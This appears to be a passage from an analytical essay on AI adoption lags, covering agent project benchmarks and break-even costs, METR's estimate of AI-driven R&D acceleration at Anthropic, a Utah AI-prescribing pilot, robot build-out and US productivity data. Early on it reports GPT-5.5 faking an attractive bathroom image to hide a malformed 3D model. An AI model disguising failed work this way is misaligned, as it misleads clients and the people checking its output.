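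Some of the improvement came from better set-ups. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work. A client would benefit from better set-ups as much as from a better model. The projects suit AI in that each comes with a written brief and files, whereas an employee often has to find out from colleagues what the task is.

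A client who cannot tell in advance which projects will succeed has to check every one. Checking is skilled work, as the Center for AI Safety found when it built an automated judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the three-dimensional model could see that it was malformed.

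Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an AI attempt costs $150, and checking it costs $60. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all.

| Chance that the AI succeeds | Expected cost with AI | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $795 | Freelancer |
| 15.8% | $715 | Freelancer |
| 41.3% | $562 | AI first |

The AI pays for itself once it succeeds in more than 35% of attempts. Models improved more than sixfold between October 2025 and mid-2026 without reaching that rate, then passed it within months. As in David's account of the reaper, adoption can stay near zero for a long time despite steady improvement, and then rise sharply. Measuring the adoption lag from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would mistake the years before break-even for hesitation.

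### AI developers as their own customers

Adoption lags should be shortest at the companies that develop AI. Their staff know a model's strengths, write their own software and can use the model months before its release. The fullest evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

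METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

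Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of AI progress may require a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

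Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the necessary speed-up is around tenfold. On these assumptions, a company with almost no adoption lag made its researchers ten times as fast but only doubled its progress, because it also needed computing power.

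Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, according to Cotra. The agreement adds less support than it seems to. In May, METR (2026) called the results of an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Code is easier to count, but more code does not always mean more research. If a researcher spends half the week programming and AI makes that part ten times as fast, a week's work takes 55% of a week, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant programming could only double the researcher's output, unless the researcher switched to projects that need more code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from Anthropic's code output that AI had plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieved, though some colleagues disagreed. METR (2026) makes a version of this argument but cautions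 that AI may write longer code for the same function, and that researchers may write programs of little value because AI makes it easy and fun.

The main estimate also has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI.

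Outsiders cannot see part of the acceleration because Anthropic has not released all of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including more of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

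METR's estimate counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. It is weaker evidence against their argument about diffusion, because Anthropic's researchers can adopt a new model without asking a regulator, an insurer or a customer, which few other workers can do.

Faster invention could widen the gap between best practice and the average of the capital in use. If AI models improve twice as fast, a firm using three-year-old models is as far behind as one using six-year-old models was before. The firm then has a stronger reason to catch up, but also a reason to wait for the next model, as in David and Olsen's model of a machine whose price is falling.

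### Permission and physical stock

Some lags exist because people have chosen them. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the supervision loosens.

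| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The delay gives doctors time to find out how often the AI makes mistakes. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a particular harm, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 3% of patients. After 500 patients without a case, the limit falls to 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not have appeared by then, which is a good reason to begin with acne and to keep checking a sample.

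A faster model would not provide this evidence any sooner, because the pace depends on the number of patients. The first two stages would take five weeks with 100 patients a week, but almost a year with 10. The lag is therefore short where demand is high, but the company may have to repeat the process for other medicines and in other states. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, so regulators can build on earlier approvals.

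Robots have to be built, so they bring back a delay that AI models mostly avoid. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate one attempt in 25 fails, so a person still has to be nearby. Even with perfect software, the number of robots would limit their effect on the average factory.

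Suppose robots could take over a million factory jobs, and manufacturers build 10,000 robots in the first year, then double production every year. They will have built 310,000 after five years and 630,000 after six. A better AI model can reach all the installed robots overnight, so for them it is a disembodied improvement. For the jobs that still have no robot, it only makes buying one more attractive.

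### American productivity in 2026

If AI were already spreading quickly through whole industries, national productivity should eventually grow faster. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which implies an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters.

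A single quarter is weak evidence of a change in trend. The bureau first estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4%, in figures Newsroom America published in August, and later revised it to 2.1%. The 0.7-point revision is a third of the growth rate for the whole year.

Economists can accept these figures and still disagree about how much AI contributed, because output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment. *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news item, suggests that the boom in capital spending may be raising efficiency. If capital per worker grew by 4% and capital earned 30% of income, the extra equipment would account for 1.2 of the 2.1 points. Some of that equipment would be data centres for AI, and their contribution would come from investment in AI, whether or not other firms had learned to use it.

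The J-curve makes measured TFP growth too low at first, but Nomura and Tatsumi warn that it could also be too high. Suppose a company's output grows by 3% and its inputs, including the consultants who install its AI, grow by 2.5%. If statisticians underestimate the consultants' work and record input growth of 2%, they will report TFP growth of 1% instead of 0.5%. Both errors can occur at once, and nobody has measured which is larger for AI.

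Estimates of how much people use AI imply only a modest contribution to productivity. Narayanan puts the share of American work hours that involve AI at 0.5 to 3.5%, enough to raise labour productivity by a total of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At the 15% gain found among customer-support agents, workers would have to start using AI in another 6.7% of all their hours to add a full percentage point in one year, and no survey shows a change that large.

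This calculation assumes that a person sits with the AI while it works. An agent that completes a project alone adds output without adding to anyone's hours of AI use, so the calculation will miss more of AI's effect as agents improve. The official figures would include that output if a company sold it, but would not show that it came from AI.

Differences between industries are only weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter, compared with 3.6% for all non-farm businesses. AI could explain this gap if it were helping offices more than factories, but so could an ordinary upturn in services.
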